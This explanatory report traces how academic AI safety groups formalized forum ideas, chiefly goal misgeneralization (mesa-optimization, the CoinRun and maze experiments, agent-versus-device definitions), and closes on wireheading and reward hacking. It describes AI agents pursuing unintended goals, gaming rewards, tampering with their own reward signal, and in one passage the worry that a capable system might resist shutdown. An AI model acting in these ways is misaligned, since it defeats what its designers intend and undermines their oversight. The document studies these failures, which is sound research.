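# How university AI safety groups turned forum ideas about alignment into machine learning papers

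## University groups, discussion forums and machine learning conferences

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their designers or users intend. Much of the early work on it appeared on two linked discussion sites, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum (together, the forum), where people could argue at length without holding an academic post. Academic machine learning, the study of programs that learn from data, is organized around peer-reviewed conferences, doctoral degrees and research grants. From about 2016, members of a few groups at Berkeley, Cambridge, New York University (NYU) and Oxford read the forum, and many wrote for it. They turned some of its ideas into academic papers with formal definitions and experiments, a process this report calls conversion.

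The two settings had little contact at first. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* begins its history of the field with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer without a university post who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, later brought the subject to academic readers. David Krueger, who started a safety lab at Cambridge in 2021, told Transformer that until recently most academics still dismissed the subject as "very fringe".

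### The forum

LessWrong is older than the AI Alignment Forum, and its users write about rationality and philosophy as well as AI. The Alignment Forum opened in a test version on 10 July 2018 and officially on 29 October, according to the EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *AI Alignment Forum*. It replaced the Agent Foundations Forum, which dated from around 2015. The LessWrong team runs both sites on one database. Anything new on the Alignment Forum automatically appears on LessWrong, according to the AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome and FAQ*, but a LessWrong post reaches the Alignment Forum only if a member or an administrator promotes it.

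In 2021 the AI Alignment Forum had only 50 to 100 members who could post without review and promote other people's work, according to the forum's *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*. Everyone else could submit a text for review, which sometimes took a few days. To admit a new member, the administrators looked for several existing members who were excited by the candidate's work; a job in alignment research was not enough. In the comments on *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership*, a post complaining about the system, an administrator explained that the team sent invitations on its own initiative and used applications only to inform its choices.

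A post has no required length or structure. It can be a proof, a literature review or six paragraphs about a worry. The AI Alignment Forum's rule of thumb is that a thought worth raising with a colleague in the lab is worth posting. A member's post is public as soon as it is submitted, and readers vote on it and argue in the comments. The founders meant this to serve the same purpose as journals and conferences, and they described the voting as distributed "peer review" (their quotation marks). In the site's first three years, several hundred researchers contributed about two thousand posts and nine thousand comments. Voters and commenters mostly shared the author's vocabulary and much of the author's outlook.

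### Conference papers

Machine learning researchers build careers by publishing papers at conferences such as NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, which count for more than most journals. Authors submit by a fixed deadline and within a page limit, usually with their names removed. Several reviewers score the paper, the authors reply, and senior researchers decide whether to accept it. Reviewers want a claim precise enough to check, a comparison with earlier published work, and usually a theorem or an experiment. An essay that persuades by analogy can be very popular on the forum but would meet none of these requirements.

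Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the safety organisation Apollo Research, told the magazine Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months. Most authors shorten the wait by posting a preprint, a version made public before or without review, usually on the server arXiv. Adam Gleave, a Berkeley graduate who founded the research nonprofit FAR.AI, told the magazine that people have usually seen a conference's big papers on Twitter before it starts. The larger delay therefore comes from running the experiments and writing them up. The quality of reviews is uneven. Reviewing is compulsory and unpaid, and enough reviewers have handed it to ChatGPT that ICML extended its ethics page to condemn the practice.

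A conference brings alignment papers to readers with no prior interest in the subject. Russell (2022) explained in *CHAI Progress Report* that his Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) sent most of its papers to the most selective mainstream conferences for this reason. He wanted its approach to become normal across the field and feared that it would otherwise stay inside a "relatively small and cloistered AI safety community".

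### Some terms from reinforcement learning

Many of the converted ideas concern reinforcement learning (RL), which means training a program by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. At each step t the program, or agent, observes a state s_t and takes an action a_t. It then receives a number R(s_t, a_t). The rule R that produces these numbers is the reward function. Training adjusts the agent's policy, its way of choosing actions, so as to maximise the expected value of

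R(s_0, a_0) + γR(s_1, a_1) + γ²R(s_2, a_2) + …

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

The designer's wishes affect this sum only through R. Suppose R gives a simulated car points for every metre it covers, but the designer also wants the car to stay on the road. Unless R deducts points for leaving the road, a car that cuts across a field scores as well as one that drives the same distance on the road.

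An out-of-distribution test puts the agent in situations that differ systematically from those in training. For a car trained on dry roads, a test on ice is out-of-distribution. Ordinary tests use new examples of the same kind as the training data, such as more dry roads, so a high score is weak evidence of how the car will drive on ice.

### How alignment writing was split in 2022

Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding AI alignment research*, tried to collect and count the whole alignment literature. They found 2,138 posts on the Alignment Forum and 707 alignment papers on arXiv, or three posts for every paper. They also gathered a little over 28,250 LessWrong posts on all subjects as a baseline. Between 2017 and 2022, output on the two main platforms grew from fewer than 20 items a year to more than 400.

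The forum and arXiv also differed in subject matter. The researchers used a language model trained on scientific papers to turn each title and abstract into a list of numbers, then sorted these into five groups with a standard clustering method. They labelled the groups by looking at who wrote in each. Work on conceptual foundations, human values and governance appeared mostly on the forum. Work on agents trained by reinforcement learning, and on systems that turn an input into an output, such as language models, appeared mostly on arXiv.

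The four most prolific authors in the cluster on agents were Sergey Levine, Pieter Abbeel, Anca Dragan and Russell, all Berkeley professors. Jacob Steinhardt and Dan Hendrycks, also at Berkeley, were the most prolific in the cluster that includes language models. In the foundations cluster, the most prolific were Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, with 154 items, and Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski of MIRI, with 95 and 94. Because the forum side also included an Oxford institute, the division between theory and experiment was sharper than the one between universities and everyone else.

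The three-to-one ratio depends heavily on which arXiv papers count as alignment research. The number of arXiv papers fell steeply after 2019 while forum posts kept rising, and Kirchner and colleagues suspected a gap in their own collection, which they had extended by hand from a list made in 2020. They therefore trained a classifier to separate alignment papers from papers that alignment papers cite, ran it over arXiv's AI section, and added the 4,621 papers that scored above 75%. With those included, arXiv leads the Alignment Forum by about five to two. But given one alignment paper and one merely cited paper, the classifier would score the alignment paper higher only about three times in four, so many of the added papers may be ordinary AI research. The safest reading is that the forum held most of what its own community recognised as alignment work.

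These counts also stop in June 2022, five months before the release of ChatGPT. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, has since told Transformer that safety is a "super, super hot topic" among computer science students, and applications to MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, rose about twentyfold in three years. The 2022 split covers the period when most of the conversions happened, but it may no longer hold.

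### How a PhD lab works

A professor runs the lab, admits a few students a year, raises money and is an author on most of its papers. The students do most of the experiments. Some supervisors assign a new student part of a project that already has a grant, but Krueger hired people who understood machine learning and cared about safety, and largely let them choose their own research directions.

Students interested in alignment had trouble finding supervisors who shared that interest, and many ended up in labs that worked on something else. Gleave, a researcher who also evaluated grants for the charitable Long-Term Future Fund, described the problem in the fund's grant report, *May 2021* (2021). He had advised applicants to put the quality of a programme ahead of the freedom to choose a topic. He estimated that training in a safety-focused lab would spare graduates six months to a year of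 reading and thinking that others had to do afterwards.

Funding comes from government fellowships, university bursaries, private endowments and the supervisor's grants, but these sources leave gaps. Amon Elders had the chance to work with the machine learning professor Michael Osborne at Oxford, but Britain had little PhD funding for foreigners after Brexit, and the Long-Term Future Fund awarded him $250,000. The fund also supplemented another Oxford student's stipend of £15,000 a year. Computing power is also limited. The Cambridge laboratory that Krueger joined had about two graphics processors per student, spread across many small machines.

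To graduate, a student must write a thesis that examiners accept. In machine learning, this is often several conference papers bound together with an introduction. The student's job prospects also depend largely on these papers, and Gleave noted that a track record from these years is hard to escape, especially when applying for faculty posts. Even a widely read forum post seldom helps with the thesis or the job search. A student with a good idea from the forum therefore had a career reason to turn it into a paper, apart from any wish to persuade outsiders.

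### The groups

**Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), Berkeley.** Russell, co-author of one of the most widely used AI textbooks, founded CHAI in 2016. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) funded the launch with $5,555,550 over five years. The grant-maker has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct charity where it does the most good. According to Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016), Russell already had about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, $280,000 from the US defence research agency DARPA and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust. Most of that money was already committed, and he did not plan to announce a center without substantial new funds.

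One stated aim of the grant was field-building. Open Philanthropy expected a center at a major university to attract researchers who would otherwise have worked on other things, and to establish alignment as part of machine learning. Its staff estimated a 50% chance that within two years CHAI would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation. A renewal in January 2021 provided $11,955,246 over five years (Good Ventures, *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)*, 2021). Good Ventures is the foundation that funds most of Open Philanthropy's grants. By April 2022 the center had nine faculty investigators and roughly 25 PhD students. Russell's *Progress Report* (2023) described a workshop in October 2022 as CHAI's first with government funding.

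Prospective doctoral students at CHAI apply through Berkeley's ordinary graduate programmes and may mention the center, according to CHAI's *Work With Us*. CHAI also used internships to find people interested in safety earlier in their careers. A 2023 notice on the Effective Altruism Forum, *CHAI internship applications are open (due Nov 13)*, invited applications from students and software engineers who wanted to move into technical safety research.

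Steinhardt joined Berkeley's statistics faculty in 2019 after a Stanford PhD on making machine learning reliable. That December he received $1,111,000 over three years to pay students working on robustness, value learning and related topics (Good Ventures, *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research (2019)*, 2019). Costs had shifted toward computing by May 2025, when the lab received $2,587,634 for that alone (Good Ventures, *UC Berkeley — Compute Resources for AI Safety Research*, 2025).

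Students here also came through Berkeley's admissions, but a fellowship program selected some of them beforehand. In 2019 Open Philanthropy chose eight machine learning PhD students from more than 175 applicants, partly for their interest in making the long-term effects of AI a central focus of their research. It committed about $2,325,000 to them over five years. The 2021 class included Collin Burns, who was about to start at Berkeley and later worked with Steinhardt.

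Krueger joined the Cambridge faculty in 2021. The Long-Term Future Fund gave him up to $200,000 for students and computing, and expected another donor, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, to repay as much as $120,000 of it. Open Philanthropy added $250,000 over four years. Gleave, who made the case for the Long-Term Future Fund's grant, wrote that CHAI was then the only academic lab with a critical mass of people in technical AI safety. He was a CHAI student, so he knew the field well and had a stake in it.

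Some of Krueger's recruits came from CHAI, the one established center. Krasheninnikov, for instance, worked with CHAI during and after a master's degree in Amsterdam, then began a PhD at Cambridge. The lab also advertised paid internships on the forum, in *Krueger Lab AI Safety Internship 2024*. Krueger has since moved to the University of Montreal.

**Alignment Research Group, NYU.** Sam Bowman, already known for his work in language processing, started this group in 2022. In an announcement on a site hosted by NYU, he told colleagues in that field that language models carried a potentially catastrophic risk for which nobody seemed prepared. He recruited through a forum post, *NYU is hiring alignment-interested researchers!*, where he described a "CHAI-inspired" center for experiments on large language models. He added that a few thoughtful forum posts could be enough to qualify people who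 had not yet begun a PhD. No other group on this list treated forum writing so openly as a credential. Open Philanthropy provided the group's first funding, for a project on debate between AI systems.

Bowman says he led the group from 2022 to 2024, and he is now on long-term leave at the AI company Anthropic. The group has continued since his move. NYU (2026) announced in July that the group had received $25,000 from Microsoft, and still listed Bowman as one of its leaders.

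Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. James Martin was an early donor, and Open Philanthropy later became a major funder. The institute belonged to the philosophy faculty, hired researchers from several disciplines, and closed in April 2024. Oxford's machine learning students worked in computer science and engineering, under supervisors such as Osborne and Yarin Gal. These teams never formed a single safety lab, but individual students connected them to the institute. Michael Cohen, for example, was a scholar there while Osborne advised his PhD. Grants to individuals, like the one to Elders, covered part of the cost.

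Oxford students also worked with Berkeley researchers. Joar Skalse began collaborating with Gleave at CHAI in 2021, and two years later they published a paper at ICML with Russell and the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate. Krasheninnikov went from Berkeley to Cambridge, and one grant-maker funded every group. These ties make the five groups look like a single network. If all five took up the same idea, that is weaker evidence of its merit than if each had discovered it separately.

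### What counts as a conversion

A paper counts as a conversion if an earlier informal text presented recognisably the same concept, and the paper cites or acknowledges that text or its author's part in the idea. The concept is recognisably the same if a reader who understood the informal text would pick out roughly the same cases as a reader who had only the paper's definition.

Requiring a citation helps exclude coincidences, since two people can notice the same problem in the same year, but it also misses some real cases. Authors who want to look respectable to reviewers have a reason to cite a journal article instead of a blog post, and ideas that spread through conversation leave no reference. Whether a paper and a post share the same concept is a matter of degree. A paper still counts as a conversion when its formal definition covers only part of what the post described, and the omitted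 part is among the most useful things to record about it.

A lot of safety research at these universities did not come from forum ideas. In 2023, for example, CHAI researchers and their collaborators published a simple strategy that beats superhuman Go programs. Russell wrote that no human player would fall for it. The work bears on safety, but it builds directly on an earlier conference paper, by Gleave and others, on attacks against reinforcement learning agents.

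Ideas also travelled from universities to the forum. As a Berkeley PhD student, Rohin Shah wrote *Value Learning*, one of the four series that the AI Alignment Forum recommends to newcomers. It drew on academic research into how a machine might infer what people want. Daniel Filan, another Berkeley student, started a podcast in December 2020 in which he asks researchers how their papers might reduce the risk from AI.

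Some of the forum's ideas had academic origins. Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, a machine that wrecks the world in pursuit of a trivial goal, appeared in a philosophy paper in 2003, six years before LessWrong opened. *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a scholarly history of the field, traces such worries back to the first computer scientists and dates the start of formal work to the 2000s, when researchers began to apply decision theory and Bayesian statistics to them. In 2000, Russell and Andrew Ng published a method for inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour. The test is whether a paper took its idea from an informal text and credited that text, so an idea that began in a journal and then spent ten years on the forum can still qualify.

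## Goal misgeneralization: how objective robustness was renamed and formalized

Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent stays competent in new conditions but pursues the wrong goal. People had discussed the problem informally, under several names, since at least 2016. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) defined it formally and demonstrated it in simulated games. The paper easily meets the test for a conversion because it cites the forum posts that distinguished competence from goals and proposed two of its experiments. Dated versions exist from nearly every stage between 2019 and 2022, so readers can compare them to see what the academic version added and left out.

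### Mesa-optimization and inner alignment

With support from MIRI, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) asked in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* what happens when training produces a program that itself runs a search. They called a system an optimizer if it searches through possible plans or outputs for those that score well on an objective represented explicitly inside it. Training searches through possible settings of a neural network, so they called it the base optimizer and its criterion the base objective. If the resulting network also runs such a search, it is a mesa-optimizer (from the Greek for "below"), and its criterion is the mesa-objective.

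Programmers choose the base objective, but the mesa-objective arises during training, and any mesa-objective that leads to high scores there can survive. Outer alignment is the problem of making the base objective match what the programmers intend, and inner alignment is the problem of making the mesa-objective match the base objective. Solving outer alignment would still leave inner alignment unsolved.

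Hubinger and colleagues imagined training an agent to reach the door in a series of mazes where every door is red. An agent that heads for doors and an agent that heads for red things would earn the same reward. In a maze with a blue door and some red objects, the second agent would navigate skilfully to a red object instead of the door. They also compared training, only as an evocative analogy, to evolution, which selected humans for genetic fitness but produced people who often choose not to have children.

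The mesa-objective is part of a network's internal workings, which are hard to inspect. The researchers therefore also defined a behavioral objective, the objective that a system appears to be optimizing. More formally, it is the reward function that a perfect method of inferring rewards from behavior would recover. They acknowledged a weakness in this definition, which is that even a bottle cap has a behavioral objective, namely to behave like a bottle cap. Any behavior is optimal for a reward function that gives 1 for exactly that behavior and 0 for everything else.

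### Two ways to fail

Mikulik (2019), one of the co-authors, published an idea left over from the project as a short forum post, *2-D Robustness*, on 30 August 2019. *2-D Robustness* proposed separate axes for capabilities and alignment, whereas researchers normally treat robustness as a single quantity, how much performance a system keeps in unfamiliar conditions. In a new situation, a system can break down, or it can competently pursue an objective its designers did not want. Mikulik thought the second failure more dangerous, since a capable system might also resist being shut down.

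Mikulik acknowledged that he had no obvious way to measure the two axes, whereas an ordinary robustness score is easy to compute. One reader suggested inferring a reward function from the system's behaviour in the new conditions, then counting how many training steps a fresh system needs to do equally well on it. Another asked whether every failure of capability could be redescribed as a failure of objective. A PhD student of Anca Dragan's at Berkeley gave the example of robots that plan by searching for good trajectories. On hard new tasks the search often fails, so the robots do badly on the reward function their programmers gave them. Since the objective is known, it is natural to blame the robots' capabilities.

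In two more forum posts in September 2019, Evan Hubinger proposed an experiment with a maze whose reward is always in the same place during training, and Matthew Barnett proposed one with a game involving keys and chests. Nobody had run either experiment by November 2020, when Hubinger used the term "objective robustness" in a post on terminology.

### The AI Safety Camp experiments

The people who ran the experiments met through AI Safety Camp, a programme that forms small teams to try out alignment research. Jack Koch and Lauro Langosco had each thought of demonstrating the failure, and Lee Sharkey suggested using Procgen, an existing set of arcade-style games. Jacob Pfau and James Le completed the team. Procgen generates new levels automatically, so agents have to learn general skills instead of memorising a route. Its designers built it to test generalization, which made it a demanding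 setting in which to look for this failure. Each agent saw only the pixels on the screen and usually trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps. A training run took about 30 hours on one graphics processor, which a group without a large laboratory could manage.

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, which is worth 10 points and is the only reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. The researchers then put it in random reachable places. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

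Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in a small share of levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure, by about two thirds according to one forum reader, and larger shares reduced it further. Even agents trained only with the coin in its usual place did not ignore it completely. They missed it somewhat less often than Langosco and colleagues calculated they would if the coin were invisible.

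The CoinRun agent may have learned to move right, or it may have learned to head for the wall beside the coin's usual position. To test which, the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time, which supports the first explanation.

The researchers trained the agent using an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward. Across 950 images from the game, the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to the critic's estimates, but they were much higher near the end of the level. In the test with the permeable wall, the critic's estimate peaked just before the agent passed through the wall, yet the actor kept moving right. An actor could therefore pursue the wrong goal even if its critic had learned the right one.

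The first maze experiment followed Hubinger's proposal. During training, a mouse had to find a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When the researchers moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. In a later test, they placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner and gradually enlarged the region. The mouse kept relying on location until the region was quite large, even though the corner was by then an unreliable guide to the cheese.

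In the second maze, the reward was a yellow diagonal line in a random position. In the test, the agent had to choose between a yellow gem, which matched the reward's colour, and a red diagonal line, which matched its shape. It went for the yellow gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding cases where it had to pass through the red line to reach the gem). In the 2021 version, an agent trained on a yellow gem also preferred colour when choosing between a yellow star and a red gem.

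The keys-and-chests game rewarded the agent for opening chests, each of which used up one key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. In test levels, which had twice as many keys as chests, the agent still sought out all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory, in a corner of the screen.

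These results held across several random seeds, the arbitrary starting numbers that make training runs differ. But the researchers had deliberately linked two features in training and then separated them, so the experiments show that the failure can happen without estimating how often it would in ordinary use.

### A new name for ICML

The team released their preprint in May 2021 as *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* and followed it with a forum post on 23 June. *The Alignment Newsletter* featured the work three days later. The team hoped to convince machine learning researchers of a problem that many forum readers already thought obvious. In the post, they attributed goals to their agents by taking the "intentional stance", the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for explaining a system by its apparent beliefs and aims. They left a formal definition outside the scope of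 the project.

A workshop at ICML 2021 listed the work under its old title, *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, with only Langosco and Sharkey as authors. The main conference published it in July 2022 under a new title. The authors were now Langosco, Koch, Sharkey, Pfau and David Krueger, and Le was no longer listed. Krueger, who headed the Cambridge lab where Langosco was based, had joined after the first preprint. He proposed the formal definition and the experiment with the enlarged cheese region, and he did much of the writing. He had already co-authored a 2018 paper on the gap between the reward a system trains on and the objective its behaviour suggests. Laurent Orseau of DeepMind joined too late for the official ICML list and appears only in the preprint version.

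The abstract changed as well. The workshop version introduced "objective robustness failures" and said they pose different risks from the problems researchers usually consider. The conference version described an agent that still avoids obstacles but goes to the wrong place, and contrasted this with failures of "capability generalization". Both versions claimed to give the first explicit demonstrations of such failures. The abstract of a later preprint added that the work formalized the distinction between the two kinds of failure.

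The team credited the new name in a footnote: "We adopt this term from Shah et al. (2022)." That paper, *Goal Misgeneralization* by Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), had not yet appeared, and the ICML paper cites it as forthcoming. Rohin Shah had advised the team from the beginning, and the ICML paper's acknowledgements credit him with the term. The team wanted to avoid having two names for the same thing and to prevent confusion with a badly specified reward. They also wanted to emphasise the connection with out-of-distribution generalization, which their reviewers already studied, without relying on any notion of optimization.

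The new name therefore came with a narrower claim. Hubinger and colleagues had been concerned with networks that search for ways to achieve an objective of their own. Langosco and colleagues stated that their work neither demonstrates nor addresses mesa-optimization. An agent can pursue the wrong goal without any internal search, and a mesa-optimizer can pursue the right goal by undesirable means. The published concept closely matches Mikulik's second kind of failure but covers only part of the 2019 report.

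### Agents and devices

The ICML paper first defines goal misgeneralization informally. An agent trained on a reward R still acts capably when conditions change, but it earns little reward because it appears to optimize a different reward, R′. The words "appears to optimize" raise the bottle cap problem again, so the definition needs a way to decide when a goal is a good explanation of behaviour.

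Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018) had already turned Dennett's distinction into a statistical comparison in *Agents and Devices*. They described a system either as a device, by a rule that maps inputs to outputs, or as an agent, by the function it optimizes. They then used Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each description from the system's behaviour alone. Krueger's proposal therefore kept the forum post's intentional stance but added a formal test.

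Let τ be a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions that the system produces. The agent mixture averages the probability of τ over possible reward functions, and the device mixture averages it over possible fixed rules d:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) η_dev(d)

Here η_agt and η_dev are priors, the weights given to each reward function or rule before seeing any behaviour. The term p_dev(τ | d) is the probability that rule d would produce the trajectory. A common choice for p_agt(τ | R) is to make it proportional to exp(R(τ)), so that trajectories with higher reward are more probable. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its reward in the new conditions is low and p_agt(τ) is greater than p_dev(τ) on average over its trajectories there.

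Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent starts in the middle of a corridor with a coin to its left. It takes four steps to the right and stops at the end. There are two candidate goals, each with a prior of 1/2. An agent heading for the right-hand end would produce this path with probability 0.8, and an agent heading for the coin would do so with probability 0.1. The agent mixture is

½ × 0.8 + ½ × 0.1 = 0.45

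There are also two candidate devices with priors of 1/2. One chooses left or right at random, so it takes four steps to the right with probability 1/16. The other always moves left, so its probability is 0. The device mixture is

½ × 1/16 + ½ × 0 = 1/32, or about 0.03

The behaviour counts as goal-directed because 0.45 is greater than 0.03. Since the agent also missed the coin and received low reward, this is goal misgeneralization. By Bayes' rule, the agent's goal was probably to reach the right-hand end, which contributed 0.40 of the 0.45 and so has a posterior probability of about 0.89.

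Whether the four steps count as goal-directed depends on which devices are on the list. Replacing the device that always moves left with one that always moves right raises the device mixture to about 0.53, and the steps no longer count. In an empty corridor, a goal of reaching the right-hand end differs little from a habit of moving right. A level with obstacles separates them better, because a system with only the habit would soon run into something.

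Langosco and colleagues tested the definition on a 20-by-20 grid. They treated every accessible square as a possible goal and compared four kinds of path. A smaller −log p means the path is more probable under the mixture.

| Path | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in its usual place, reached | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal moved, system goes to the old place | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
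| Start moved, system wanders | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goal moved, system finds it | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The method correctly identifies the wandering path as the only one without a goal. It gives the misdirected and successful paths equally high scores for agency, and only the reward distinguishes them.

The researchers computed the mixtures only for this grid, using paths generated by rules they wrote rather than by a trained network. They acknowledged that useful priors over goals are hard to define, that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, and that the scheme fits multi-agent systems poorly. In CoinRun and the other games, the evidence that an agent had a goal still came from watching its behavior.

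### DeepMind's definition

Shah had moved from Berkeley to DeepMind, and DeepMind (2022) presented his group's paper on 7 October, about three months after ICML. The group wanted a definition that would also cover systems trained without reinforcement learning. In their definition, a model is capable of a task if a little extra training or a better prompt could get it to do the task well quickly, compared with teaching it from scratch. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if it already does the corresponding task well without such help. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in a new setting, the model is capable of the intended task but its behaviour is consistent only with some other goal.

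A failure can meet one definition but not the other. For example, a CoinRun agent might run expertly to the end of the level because it cannot recognise a coin anywhere else. This is goal misgeneralization under the ICML definition, since the agent earns little reward and behaves as if it had a goal. Shah and colleagues would call it a capability failure if quick tuning could not teach the agent to find the coin. Their definition covers only the more worrying case, in which the agent has the necessary skill but uses it for something else. Neither definition requires the model to represent a goal internally.

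The DeepMind definition is easier to apply to a large model because a researcher can test whether a little tuning gets the model to perform a task. But the definition doesn't set a threshold for tuning a model "quickly", and the group called its account of capability provisional.

One added example was a game in which agents collected apples and picked up shields for protection against monsters. Agents trained on episodes of 25 steps almost always had monsters around them during training. In episodes of 200 steps, they kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, and so collected fewer apples. Agents trained on episodes of 100 steps had experienced time without monsters and did not make this mistake.

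Another example came from Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. The researchers prompted it with ten example dialogues about evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3, each with exactly two unknown values to ask about. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly. But when asked to evaluate 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?" before giving the answer, as if it had to ask at least one question, even though the prompt included an instruction to answer once all the values were known.

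Most of these cases were constructed deliberately, like the ICML ones, but one arose by accident, and a colleague pointed it out to Shah's group. An agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it too and scored far worse than a random policy. The agent received its past rewards as an input, so it had the information it needed to detect the mistake. The group's examples could not show how likely such failures are in practice, and the group called for systematic work on that question.

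### Whether there is a correct way to generalize

Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, was an early user of the new term. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), he distinguished failures of goals from failures of capability in much the same way. He later changed his mind about the name, and in *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology* he gave it as an example of how alignment researchers had confused themselves by adapting their ideas for machine learning researchers. He thinks the deeper problem is that "correct generalization isn't a well-defined concept".

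Training covers a limited set of situations, and many goals fit all of them. An agent rewarded for reaching red doors could learn to seek doors or to seek red things. Saying that the agent misgeneralized suggests that training contained a right answer that it failed to learn. *Misgeneralization as a misnomer*, a 2023 forum post, made a related complaint using the example of evolution. It argued that primates that invent condoms have not misgeneralized a concept of genetic fitness, because they never had one.

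Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, gave the best reply in the comments on that post. He treated "generalization" as a neutral term for whatever a trained system does in new situations. The prefix "mis" then means that the result differs from what the programmer intended, just as a programmer might say that software did the wrong thing, so the term does not require an objectively correct way to generalize. Another commenter accepted the point but thought the word would still mislead people, and suggested "malgeneralization".

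Byrnes's reply works well for CoinRun. The researchers had written a rule that awards 10 points for the coin wherever it is, so they had defined the right behaviour before they moved the coin. The reply works less well for the maze with the yellow line, because a reward for yellow lines does not determine whether a red line or a yellow gem is the better substitute. Langosco and colleagues called the result goal misgeneralization only if the agent was meant to collect lines. Ngo's description is more accurate for the maze, because the failure exists only once somebody has stated an intention that the training did not specify.

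The disagreement is partly about emphasis, since Shah and colleagues also attributed the problem to feedback that fits several goals. One of the ICML paper's authors conceded in the same comments that their definition had many flaws. It applies a reward function outside the conditions the function was written for, which is questionable, and an agent's goal may concern things that the reward function cannot describe. The commenter knew of no alternative without similarly large flaws.

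### Language models

Outside games, the intended goal is usually harder to state. Shah and colleagues discussed InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model trained on human ratings to be helpful, truthful and harmless. When asked about shoplifting, it gave detailed advice. It may have learned to give informative answers to harmless questions and then done the same for harmful ones. But OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness first during training, so they may have rewarded such answers, in which case the feedback itself was at fault. The group left open which explanation was correct.

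Later work has mostly kept the name and the coin example but dropped the mixtures. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) restated the informal version of the ICML definition. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* both used the coin example to explain how an AI system could acquire an unintended goal. A more recent formal definition, in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), does not use devices. It requires an agent to perform capably on the training objective in the original conditions. In the new conditions, the agent must perform capably on some other objective and very badly on the training objective.

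Researchers have also studied emergent misalignment, in which further training a language model on a narrow subject makes it behave badly on many others. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) discusses it alongside goal misgeneralization as a form of unintended generalization. Researchers have produced the effect with harmful advice, examples of reward hacking and even unpopular aesthetic preferences. It fits the 2022 definitions imperfectly, because a model trained on harmful advice has received bad examples, whereas the CoinRun agent received a correct reward. But the model could still learn different lessons from those examples, such as giving bad advice on one subject or being harmful in general. A closer parallel is the 2023 finding that even harmless training data can weaken a model's safety training.

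Adding randomly placed coins worked in CoinRun because the researchers knew which feature had misled the agent. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), which cites Shah and colleagues, describes a different approach for language models. Developers train the model on data that contains an unwanted trait and include an instruction to show that trait. This can suppress the trait when the model is later used without the instruction.

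## Reward tampering and reward hacking: from wireheading to formal definitions

In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner implanted electrodes in the brains of rats and let the animals switch on the current by pressing a button. The rats pressed it so persistently that they forgot to eat and sleep. Wireheading takes its name from such experiments. In AI, it means that an agent takes control of its own reward signal instead of doing the work the signal is supposed to measure. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard connected the rats to a 2011 paper in which Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau imagined a "delusion box" that lets an agent control its own observations, and showed that RL agents would choose to use it.

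LessWrong users argued about wireheading for years without settling on a definition. Armstrong, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, tried to define it using the example of an AI whose job is to raise the air pressure. If the AI rewrites its reward counter or rigs the world's barometers, it is clearly wireheading. Building a small dome around each barometer and pumping in air also seems like wireheading, but if the domes grow and merge until one covers the planet, the AI has done its job. Armstrong proposed that an AI wireheads when it takes over a measuring system much smaller than the thing being measured, though how much smaller remained a matter of judgement.

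### Bad rewards, hacking and tampering

A badly written reward is a fault in the reward function itself, and it exists before anyone trains an agent. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) gives the example of a recommender system meant to improve its users' well-being. Well-being is hard to measure, so engineers reward the system for clicks or watch-time instead.

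An agent is reward hacking when it scores well on the stated reward while doing badly on what the designers intended. In 2016 OpenAI researchers trained an agent on a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets. The scoring worked as programmed, but the agent circled a small lagoon, hit the same targets again and again, and lost every race.

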